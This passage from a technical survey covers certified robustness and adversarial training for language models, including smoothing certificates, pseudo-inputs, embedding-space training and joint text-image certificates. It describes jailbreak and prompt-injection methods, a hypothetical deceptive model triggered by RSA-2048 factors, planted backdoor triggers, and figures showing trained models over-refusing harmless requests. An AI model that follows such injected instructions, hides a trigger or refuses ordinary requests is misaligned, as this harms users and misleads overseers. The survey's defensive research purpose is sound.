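The bound depends on how many tokens change, but not on which ones or what replaces them. One estimate of p_A therefore covers a huge number of prompts. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, about 3 × 10²² sequences differ from the original in exactly four positions.

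A keyword detector shows why the bound can't be better. Suppose f scores 1 when the token "explosive" is visible and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, a prompt containing the token once has p_A = 0.9. Replacing that token reduces the average to 0, exactly as the bound allows. A method that uses only p_A can't distinguish this detector from a better one with the same average, and Chen and colleagues prove that no such method can improve on the bound. To certify d changes, p_A must exceed 1 − β^d, so for any d tokens, the detector must recognise the request in at least some copies that hide all of them.

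### How the threshold sets the radius

In the best case, f gives every masked copy a score of 1, so p_A = 1 and the bound is β^d. The certificate then holds as long as β^d is at least τ. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for changes anywhere in the prompt. The largest possible radius is therefore 4, because 0.1⁴ = 10⁻⁴ is above the threshold and 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵ is below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a single change lowers the bound to 0.1, so the radius is 0.

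The table gives the largest radius for other masking rates, still assuming that p_A = 1.

| Share of tokens hidden (β) | Radius at τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Radius at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 94 | 6 |

So a useful radius requires either a very low threshold or a very high masking rate. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold. Even then, p_A must be at least 1 − β^d + τ to certify d changes. With β = 0.1, the minimum is 90.005% for one change, 99.005% for two, 99.905% for three and 99.995% for four.

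Proving such a high p_A takes many samples. Chen and colleagues ran the detector on a million noised copies of each prompt. If it flags all of them, they can conclude with 99% confidence that p_A is at least 0.9999954. With 10,000 copies, the lower bound is 0.99954, which limits the radius to 3. They calculated that this smaller sample would have reduced the average radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39 across six test configurations. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would have reduced the average radius to zero.

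At a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the smoothed detector flags a prompt if f classifies about one in 22,000 of its masked copies as harmful. It would therefore block a cooking question if f misclassified one in 10,000 of the question's masked copies. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, but they acknowledge that this isn't an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The certificate doesn't limit false alarms either, because a detector that flags every prompt is perfectly robust in this sense.

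A low threshold also takes a lot of computation to enforce, because the certificate applies to the exact average, which a working system has to estimate. Suppose an attacker changes four tokens and the average falls to 10⁻⁴, the lowest value that the bound allows when p_A = 1. If f gives only yes-or-no answers, the system would need about 46,000 masked copies to have a 99% chance of getting even one that f flags. With 100 copies, the chance is about 1%.

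### Replacing tokens instead of hiding them

The program can also add noise by swapping a token, with probability β, for another one chosen at random from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V entries, each of the other tokens appears with probability α = β/(V − 1).

Suppose the attacker changes one token. There are three kinds of noised copy:

- The original token is still there. This has probability 1 − β for x and α for x′.
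- Some third token is there. This has probability β − α for both prompts.
- The attacker's token is there. This has probability α for x and 1 − β for x′.

The worst possible detector gives its high scores to copies that are common for x and rare for x′. It uses up the first kind, then the second, and turns to the third only if it has to. When p_A lies between 1 − β and 1 − α, this gives

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β) + α,

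which is the masking bound plus α. Once p_A exceeds 1 − α, the detector also has to give high scores to the third kind, and p_adv rises (1 − β)/α times as fast as p_A. If p_A is exactly 1, the radius is unlimited. Random replacement can turn x into any sequence of the same length, so f must give all of them a score of 1. Masking guarantees only β^d even in this case.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p_A, β and τ, random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking, provided β is at most 1 − 1/V. With a tiny vocabulary, the difference can be large. If V = 11, β = 0.1 and p_A = 0.995, then α is 0.01. Masking guarantees an average of 0.095 after one change, and replacement guarantees 0.55.

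For a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, α is about 0.000002, and both methods guarantee about 0.095. Replacement gains a real advantage only when p_A exceeds 0.999998, and a million samples can't establish that at 99% confidence. In a large vocabulary, random noise almost never produces the token the attacker chose, so a random token does little more than hide the original, as a mask does. For any fixed p_A below 1, the advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

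The calculation for several changes uses the same idea. The program groups copies by i, the number of changed positions where the copy differs from x, and j, the number where it differs from x′. It can treat copies with the same i and j together because each is (α/(1 − β))^(j−i) times as likely for x′ as for x. With four changes, there are 15 groups instead of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of tokens.

The theorem compares the two methods at equal p_A, but random tokens may disrupt a detector more than masks do. In practice the results were close, with an average radius of about two tokens for the GPT-4o detector under either kind of noise.

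Neither certificate covers insertions or deletions. One extra token at the start of a prompt shifts all the others by one position, so the token at every position may change. A single typo can have a similar effect if the tokenizer splits the misspelt word into more tokens than the original.

### Allowing only synonyms

An earlier method, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), keeps the texts readable by drawing each word's replacements from a pool of up to 100 related words. To classify a text, its smoothed classifier repeatedly replaces every word with a random member of that word's pool and returns the most frequent label.

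Here the overlap between pools replaces β. If an attacker changes "good" to "great" and the two words' pools share 99 of their 100 words, then 99% of the noised copies of one sentence are equally likely to come from the other. If the attacker changes R words with overlaps q₁ to q_R, the probability of any label changes by at most 1 − q₁q₂…q_R. The winning label's probability could fall by this amount while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the certificate requires a lead of more than twice this amount.

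If twenty words are changed and each has an overlap of 0.99, the product is about 0.82, and the winning label needs a lead of 0.36. With an overlap of 0.95, the product is about 0.36 and the required lead is 1.28, which is impossible. However, large overlaps are common because Ye and colleagues built the pools from chains of synonyms. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, all its members have the same pool, and replacing one with another does not lower the product.

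This made it possible to certify texts in which an attacker may replace every word. For a convolutional network, the method certified 81.2% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for the two 2019 methods that use interval bounds. On Amazon reviews, it certified 24.9%, compared with 14.0% and 12.4% for the earlier methods. The method needs only the model's outputs, so Ye and colleagues could also apply it to BERT, a pre-trained transformer too complex for the earlier methods. With BERT, they certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews. An ordinary BERT classifier labelled 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after an attacker replaced words with synonyms.

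The size of the pools affects certified accuracy. For the convolutional network, pools of 20 words gave 65.6% because they overlapped too little. Pools of 1,000 words gave 65.1%, mainly because replacing words so freely reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.1% to 67.5%.

### Insertion, deletion and reordering

In 2023, Zhang, Hong and colleagues, in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to four kinds of change: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. They represent a text as a list of word embeddings together with a record of each word's position. Each kind of change has its own noise and its own measure of distance:

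- For substitutions, the noise favours close synonyms over distant ones. The radius limits the sum of the synonyms' ranks. A radius of 200 for a 50-word text allows each word to become any of its four closest synonyms.
- For reordering, the noise shuffles words within groups. The radius limits the total number of places that words move.
- For insertions, the noise shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. One radius limits the movement of words and another limits the change in the embeddings.
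- For deletions, the noise shuffles the text and blanks out words at random. One radius limits the movement and another limits the number of blanks.

The experiments used 100,000 noised copies of each text and a confidence level of 99.9%. For a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, the best certified accuracy was 89.6% for substitution, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. These figures count a text as certified however small its radius.

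The radii for insertion and deletion also don't translate into numbers of words. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) worked out what they mean as edit distances. In the *Text-CRS* representation, deleting the first word of an n-word text moves the resulting blank n − 1 places to the end and moves each of the other n − 1 words forward by one. The total movement is 2(n − 1), but the radius for movement can't exceed n. For a 200-word review, this deletion requires a movement radius of 398, but the maximum is 200. The certificate can cover the deletion of a word near the end, but in a text of more than two words it can't guarantee safety against a single deletion at any position.

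Huang and colleagues instead delete words at random and close the gaps. They took the method from earlier research on detecting malware, where it handled only two labels, and extended it to any number. The proof resembles the one for masking. If an attacker inserts k words, the noise deletes all of them with probability p^k, where p is the deletion rate. The classifier then receives what it would have received from the original text. If the attacker removes k words, the noise would have removed the same words from the original with probability p^k.

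The worst case for a given number of edits turns out to be all substitutions. The winning label's probability can then fall by 1 − p^r after r edits, and the runner-up's can rise by the same amount. If the lead was originally m, the label stays the same as long as

p^r > 1 − m/2.

With a perfect lead of m = 1, this is the masking rule with a threshold of one half. A deletion rate of 10% would certify no edits, while a rate of 90% certifies six. *CERT-ED* therefore uses very heavy noise instead of the very low threshold that Chen and colleagues used. If the lead is 0.8, a deletion rate of 90% certifies four edits of any kind, 15 if the attacker can only remove words, or five if the attacker can only add them.

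Long documents often remain recognisable after losing most of their words. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on texts with words deleted. The table shows the results they highlighted for each dataset. Accuracy is the percentage of unaltered texts the classifier labels correctly, and the radius is measured in word edits of any kind.

| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | Median radius |
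|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

The median radius for spam and unreliable news is the largest that a 90% deletion rate allows. Raising the rate to 99% increases the median for spam to 25 edits but lowers accuracy to 84.2%. News summaries are too short for a 99% deletion rate, which leaves accuracy at 25.1%, no better than guessing among the four topics.

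Each certificate used 5,000 copies, with 95% confidence, and took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds on one graphics processor. An earlier method called RanMASK, which hides words instead of deleting them, took between 4.0 and 17.8 seconds. RanMASK covers only substitutions, but its median radii were no larger than those of *CERT-ED*. They were the same on four of the five tasks and smaller by one on satirical news. *CERT-ED* also covers insertions and deletions, which makes the certified region much larger. On satirical news, it certified sets of texts up to 10¹⁰ times as large as RanMASK's at the same accuracy.

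### A certificate without sampling

All the smoothing certificates have a small chance of being wrong, and each takes thousands of runs of the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid both problems by limiting how much a single edit can change a classifier's scores. Let the margin be the difference between the score of the winning label and that of another label. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, the label stays ahead for at least

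⌊margin / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number G is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, the certified radius is 2.

Edit distance applies to text, but the layers of a network work with sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a distance that works for both. It is the smallest total over all the ways to turn one sequence of vectors into another by inserting, deleting and substituting vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and substituting one vector for another adds the distance between them. An insertion at the start of a text therefore adds only the length of the new vector, even though every later vector shifts position.

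They derive a limit for each layer of a convolutional network and multiply the limits:

G = (limit for the embeddings) × (limit for each convolution) × (limit for the final scores).

The limit for the embeddings is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between any two, whichever is greater. A convolution reads a short window of neighbouring vectors, so its limit is the sum of the effects one vector can have from each position in the window. During training, each layer divides its output by its limit, which keeps G at or below 1.

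The experiments used networks with one convolutional layer that read text character by character. An edit could insert, delete or replace any character. The table gives percentages of texts. The "exhaustive check" column is the share that a network labels correctly after any one edit, found by trying every possible edit. For each task, the table uses the version of the network that did best at two edits.

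| Task | Accuracy | One edit, exhaustive check | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified | Time, exhaustive check | Time, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 29 s | 0.0097 s |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 s | 0.0022 s |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 979 s | 0.014 s |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 69.6 | 61.0 | 28.7 | 6.8 | 134 s | 0.0027 s |

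The exhaustive check is slow because an AG News text can have up to 85,686 variants one edit away. Interval bounds take about as long because they first run every variant through the early layers, and they can't handle two edits in this setting. The paper describes its method as four to seven orders of magnitude faster, but the difference in the reported times is three to five orders of magnitude.

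The bound is nearly exact for fake news, where the test used only 50 texts. Elsewhere it misses many texts that are safe. On AG News, the network withstands any single edit for 62.1% of texts, but the method can prove this for only 38.8%.

Limiting G also reduces accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, ordinary training gave between 86% and 89% accuracy, but one edit could change the margin so much that the method certified nothing. With G held to 1, accuracy was between 63% and 67%, while always giving the same answer would score about 56%. Penalising a large G during training produced networks that were either accurate but impossible to certify, or little more accurate than always giving the same answer.

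The method doesn't yet extend to current language models. Their tokenizers group characters into tokens before the network processes them, so a certificate for typing errors would also need a bound on how much one changed character can alter the token sequence. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so transformers lack the per-layer bounds that make the method fast for convolutional networks.

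## The case for training and certifying on inputs that no text can produce

Regions defined by counting edits contain no impossible inputs. Boxes around lists of substitutes contain some, which researchers accept only because the boxes make the proof fast. A third group of researchers includes impossible inputs deliberately, arguing that a region much larger than the set of real texts can be easier to search and to certify.

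### Why more attacks can mean an easier proof

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the argument a general form in 2018. Suppose an adversary searches for an input on which a model behaves badly. The simplest certificate that no such input exists is a list of every input with a check of each one. This list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is exponentially hard for the same reason. Mathematicians call such a pair of problems primal and dual. In Christiano's account, a proof system gives the adversary additional attacks. If these are well chosen, the adversary's task becomes manageable and the matching certificate becomes short.

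A small example shows how. An attacker can add any of three phrases to a prompt, but no two of them together, and each phrase raises a risk score by 1. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for a phrase that is present and 0 for one that isn't. The highest possible score is 1, but establishing this by trial means going through the combinations. Now let the attacker include a phrase "by half", so that each x can be any number from 0 to 1, subject to

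x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1.

The best attack uses half of each phrase and scores 1.5. Adding the three rules and dividing by two gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5, which proves in one line that no attack does better. If the model misbehaves only at scores above 2, this bound proves that no real prompt can make it misbehave. But the proof fails if the model misbehaves at scores above 1.2, because the bound also covers the 1.5 attack, which nobody could carry out.

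Developers can train the model until even attacks that no text could produce fail. Christiano thought this might make verification feasible, provided that the model can easily satisfy the property with room to spare. The film-review classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained on interval bounds are consistent with this view, since the share of reviews that withstood attack and the share proven robust differed by less than one percentage point.

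Bad behaviour is already hard to define for real inputs, and this approach also requires defining it for half a phrase. Christiano suggested extending whatever checker is available to the enlarged set of inputs, and accepted that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning instead of being a certificate in the usual sense.

### Pseudo-inputs

In 2019, Evan Hubinger developed another of Christiano's proposals in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs where a model fails, and the developers train the model to do better on them. Hubinger was concerned with a model that performs well in training but behaves "unacceptably" on some input after release. By this standard, making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful is acceptable.

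The adversary may be unable to construct the input that triggers a model's bad behavior. Hubinger's example, from Christiano, is a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had factored at the time. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them. Somebody might still publish them once the model is in use.

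Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary submit a description instead, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls this a pseudo-input. An overseer, with tools for inspecting the model's internals, then estimates how the model would behave. Christiano set two conditions for the scheme:

- It is still easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
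- If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

The conditions pull against each other. If the adversary may submit "whatever inputs would make this model want to do harm", its job is trivial, but no model can pass. Christiano's solution was to forbid such descriptions. Hubinger preferred to weight each description by its plausibility, using the product

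(chance that the description fits a situation in deployment) × (chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does).

A one-in-a-million situation in which the model is certain to misbehave then counts as much as a one-in-a-thousand situation with a one-in-a-thousand risk.

### Testing the conditions on an embedding ball

The vectors in a ball around a harmful request's token embeddings can also serve as pseudo-inputs. Whether a model can behave acceptably on all of them depends partly on the definition of acceptable behavior. If the definition is never giving a harmful answer, a model can meet it at any radius by refusing every input in the ball. But a large enough ball contains every text with the same number of tokens, so the model would also refuse harmless requests of that length.

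Finding a failure is much easier in a ball of input vectors than among texts. An adversary can use the gradient to find which small change to each vector makes a harmful answer more likely, whereas a search over tokens has to try thousands of replacements. But a gradient search can miss failures, as it did with Gowal and colleagues' image of a handwritten eight. Ataei showed that finding the exact worst case over boxes is NP-hard even for one attention head.

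The argument also depends on the real attacks lying inside the region. The ball covers only changes to the vectors of existing tokens, so no radius is large enough to include a longer text. Many attacks on chatbots lie outside it because they append a string of tokens or rewrite the request at greater length. If training on the ball protects a model against such attacks, it does so by generalisation, which has to be tested by experiment.

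### Training on perturbed embeddings

By 2024, Mazeika and colleagues had trained a chatbot on text attacks, with a method called R2D2 that needed 2,570 passes through the model to construct a single attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search over tokens with one over embeddings. Their main method, CAT, works as follows for each harmful request in the training data:

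1. Draw an ℓ2 ball around each token's embedding. The radius was between 5% and 30% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.
2. Take ten gradient steps inside the balls towards vectors that make a particular harmful answer more likely.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that, at those vectors, a refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

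A variant called CAPO drops the fourth step. It trains the model's odds of refusing over giving the harmful answer towards a fixed multiple of the original model's odds on the unperturbed request. The multiple is usually e², or about 7.4, and once the model reaches it, training no longer pushes it further towards refusal.

Constructing one attack took 20 passes through the model. A full CAPO run took 552,960 passes, while R2D2 took 165.6 million, about 299 times as many. The experiments covered five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the table gives results for three of them. The two attack columns show the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. The last column shows the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

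| Model | Training | Attack: added tokens | Attack: rewriting by another model | Conversation score (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | ordinary | 25 | 40 | 8.14 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 40 | 7.39 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 7.53 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | ordinary | 70 | 27.5 | 5.76 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 15 | 4.64 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 4.58 | 100 |
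| Mistral-7B | ordinary | 87.5 | 90 | 6.74 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 5.81 | 100 |

Training on vectors that no text produces protected against text, including text outside the balls. The perturbations were responsible, because the same fine-tuning without them brought almost no improvement. But rewriting still worked on most harmful requests to Mistral-7B, and CAT left Phi-3-Mini refusing about a third of harmless requests, all of them phrased like the harmful ones ("Tell me a story").

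### What later work found

*MixAT* (2025) tested such models against seven kinds of attack and counted a request as broken if at least one worked. Continuous training alone did poorly by this measure. The paper's method rewrites a request persuasively, then draws the ball around the embeddings of the rewritten text. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests broken after each kind of training. The last two columns give the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking requests that a model answered.

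| Model | Broken: balls only | Broken: rewritten text only | Broken: balls around rewritten text | Harmless answered, ordinary model | Harmless answered, balls around rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 47.2 |

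This is the best evidence that impossible inputs are useful in training, since adding them to rewritten text cut the number of broken requests by well over half in every model. It also shows that the centre of the ball matters as much as its size. But three of the four models ended up refusing more than half of the harmless requests, so good behaviour throughout these balls was probably not "easy enough" for them.

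Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical account of why robustness carries over from embeddings to text. They studied a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and an attacker who tampers with the last few examples. They proved an upper bound on the model's error that falls as the radius used in training grows. The theorem doesn't cover chatbots, but they used it to change the training objective in a way that improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models.

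In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) changed which failures training concentrates on by weighting each example by e^(loss/T). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at T = 1 and 55% at T = 10. For Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, this reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44% to 21%. One version reduced the rate to zero for Llama-3-8B, but that model then answered only 65% of harmless requests.

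Results were less favourable for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) inserted ten adjustable vectors into the hidden instructions during training and tried six versions of the method on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks. In one version, the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 46.5% to 25.9%. The team returned to text attacks, partly because real attackers have to supply text, and trained on the strongest of 240 attempted injections per example. These six trials don't rule out better versions, but they show that searching over vectors, which takes less compute than searching over text, doesn't always produce useful training data.

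### Perturbing internal states

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the model. If f is the first part of a network and g the rest, the adversary changes f(x) to f(x) + δ, and training teaches g to give the safe answer anyway. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used for comparison, the adversary took 16 gradient steps and could perturb the embeddings and three later layers, with the ℓ2 norm of δ below 6.0. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that internal states are chosen because they represent concepts more abstractly, so training there may change behaviour more lastingly.

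This comes closer to Hubinger's pseudo-inputs than a ball around a prompt does. An adversary that can't factor RSA-2048 might still be able to produce the internal state that the correct factors would cause. Simpler triggers provide some evidence for this. Xhonneux and colleagues note that Casper and colleagues' latent training made models more likely, in some cases, to forget triggers planted in their training data. Results against text attacks have been mixed. In *MixAT*'s tests, at least one attack worked on 40% of requests to a publicly released Llama3-8B model with latent training, and on 67.5% when the team repeated the training with the public code.

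None of these training methods produces a certificate. If an attack fails on all 40 test requests, the true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence, and a different attack might succeed more often. A certificate would need a sound bound over the whole ball for models with billions of parameters, but the transformer verifiers described earlier struggled with GPT-2. Christiano's argument requires both an easier search and a matching proof, and only the search has become practical for chatbots.

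### Images as real continuous inputs

Many models accept images as well as text. An attacker who controls the image can change its pixels in very small steps, so nearly every point in a norm ball around it is, up to rounding, an image they could upload. The same holds for audio. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models that reason over images in internal vectors instead of words have limited robustness to pixel changes, and that an image altered to mislead one model can also mislead another.

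In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues certified LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images. They paired a fixed harmful request with many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and had a second model judge each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives an ℓ2 radius within which no change to the image can reverse the majority.

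The judge makes mistakes. If it errs at rate e on both kinds of answer and labels a share q as harmless, the true share is

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.94. Seferis and colleagues prove that q underestimates p whenever q is above one half and e is below one half, so they can use q without knowing e. But the proof assumes that the judge passes harmful answers at the same rate as it rejects harmless ones. If 40% of the answers are harmless, and the judge passes a fifth of the harmful ones and rejects no harmless ones, q is 0.52, and the method could certify a harmless majority that doesn't exist.

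With 100 noisy images instead of 10,000, the method took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors and obtained about half the average radius. For at least one request, it could certify nothing because most of the answers were harmful under noise alone. The radii are also small. With σ = 0.5 and all 10,000 answers harmless, the certified radius is about 1.6, while the distance between an all-black and an all-white image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 is 388. A radius of 1.6 allows each value in such an image to change by about one brightness step.

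### A joint certificate for text and images

An attacker may change the text and the image together, and separate certificates for each don't cover this. Suppose a smoothed detector gives a harmful pair an average score of 0.9 and flags any pair that scores at least 0.1. If the noise hides each token with probability 0.25, changing one token can reduce the average to 0.15 at worst. An image change of length 2σ can reduce it to 0.24 at worst. Both certificates hold because both scores are above 0.1, but applying the image bound after the text bound gives only 0.001, which is too low to guarantee that the detector flags the pair when both change.

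That figure is too pessimistic, because the worst classifier for the text change isn't also the worst for the image change that follows. The changed token is hidden in a quarter of the noised copies. In the worst case, these copies contribute 0.15 to the original average, so their own average score is 0.6. The image change can reduce that score to 0.04, which contributes 0.01 to the overall average. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives this exact joint worst case for general token noise combined with Gaussian image noise. Computing it takes less than a second once the model has scored the noised copies.

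They applied it to LLaVA-Guard, a detector of unsafe content, using memes whose text and picture were harmless alone but unsafe together. The averages below are for the 100 examples on which at least one method could certify something.

| Certificate | Image radius | Tokens appended | Tokens changed anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 | – |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 | 1.02 |
| Joint | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 | 0.33 |

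The joint certificate loses little strength when the attacker can only append tokens, but it is much weaker when the attacker can change any token. Delattre and colleagues attribute this weakness to the prompts, in which one or two words often decide whether a meme is unsafe.

The image radii depend heavily on the threshold, which is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier text certificates. For images alone, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At σ = 1, the second term adds 3.91 even if the detector classifies only half of the noised copies as unsafe. An average radius of 3.99 therefore doesn't mean that the detector recognises these memes reliably under noise. With a threshold of one half, most of the radius would disappear. The default procedure also takes about 500 seconds per example on a fast graphics processor.

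### Attackers with no reason to stay close

A small ball makes sense when the attacker has to get the altered input past a person, or when that input must still serve its original purpose. Someone posting a hateful meme needs it to remain readable, which limits how much they can change it, although an ℓ2 radius is a crude measure of that limit.

A user who wants a chatbot to answer a harmful request has no such constraint. In the attacks that Seferis and colleagues defended against, the picture could be unrelated to the request, so the attacker could start from any picture. A certificate around one harmless photograph doesn't cover an attacker who uploads a different one.

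Anyone can download an open-weight model and feed vectors straight into its first layer. Inputs that no text can produce then become real inputs, but nothing keeps them inside the ball that a certificate covers. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation as a check on their attack, the attack broke every model they had trained. Users can also retrain the weights. A certificate applies to a function with particular weights, so it doesn't cover the retrained model.

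## The case for guarantees that start from no particular prompt

Attackers need not stay close to any particular prompt, so some researchers seek guarantees that are not centred on one. Token sequences up to a given length form a finite set, so one could try to prove a property for all of them. Where that is infeasible, a weaker guarantee can put an upper bound on the probability of a given answer for any prompt, or on how often a model fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution.

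### A short proof for a tiny transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head. A computer can try all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives each model's exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. Four numbers was the longest input for which this was feasible.

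A shorter proof requires some knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention, which is enough for the model to output 40.

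The first saving comes from the way attention averages. Take the input 50, 10, 20, 30 and compare the score of some wrong answer with the score of 50. As in Ataei's analysis of a single head, multiplying out the denominator turns the comparison into a sum with one term per number,

S = s(50) + s(10) + s(20) + s(30),

and the wrong answer loses if S is negative. Leaving aside the effect of position, each term depends only on its own number and on the last number, which supplies the query. The sums for the inputs 50, 10, 10, 30 and 50, 20, 20, 30 add up to exactly 2S. If the model answers both of these correctly, S must be negative, and the model also gets the original input right. The proof therefore needs to examine only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

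Still shorter proofs examine two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest, which can make the bound very loose. Suppose one part of a model contributes −y to a score and another contributes y + z, where y runs from 0 to 10 and z from −1 to 1. The total is z, so it is never below −1. Adding the minimum of each part, as interval bounds do, gives −10 − 1 = −11. Gross and colleagues avoid this by averaging the second part over z, which gives y, and moving that average into the first part. The first part becomes 0, the second becomes z, and the bound is −1, the true minimum.

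The table shows what this trick is worth, along with the general trade-off. The accuracies are averages over the 151 models.

| What the proof examines | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking combinations of three instead of every input makes the proof about four million times shorter and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 loosens the bound by another 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the simplified description matched the model's weights more closely.

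A mistaken interpretation of the model can't make such a proof unsound. The theorem establishes that, for any weights, a certain calculation gives a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. If the researchers have misunderstood the model, that bound is too low to be useful.

The guarantee is about average accuracy, however, and a safety property usually has to hold for every input. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, although the average model errs on only about 13,000.

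Small, patternless deviations in the weights make the method difficult to extend to larger models. The matrix that determines where the head attends is almost perfectly simple, with one component about 600 times as large as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that multiply to form it, and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the proof established nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, the problem would get worse with every added layer.

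### Transformer programs and automata

Instead of analysing trained weights, one can start from something built to be analysed. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count symbols in a text and compare the counts. Earlier research linked it closely to what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program that checks whether square brackets are balanced needs four rules:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
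2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Record a violation wherever the second count exceeds the first.
4. Accept if there have been no violations and the two counts are equal.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built the first automatic verifier for this language. It turns each count into a running total that changes as symbols arrive, then passes the result to an existing verifier for control software. A successful proof covers strings of every length. For instance, the verifier can show that two programs accept exactly the same strings, or it can supply a string on which they differ.

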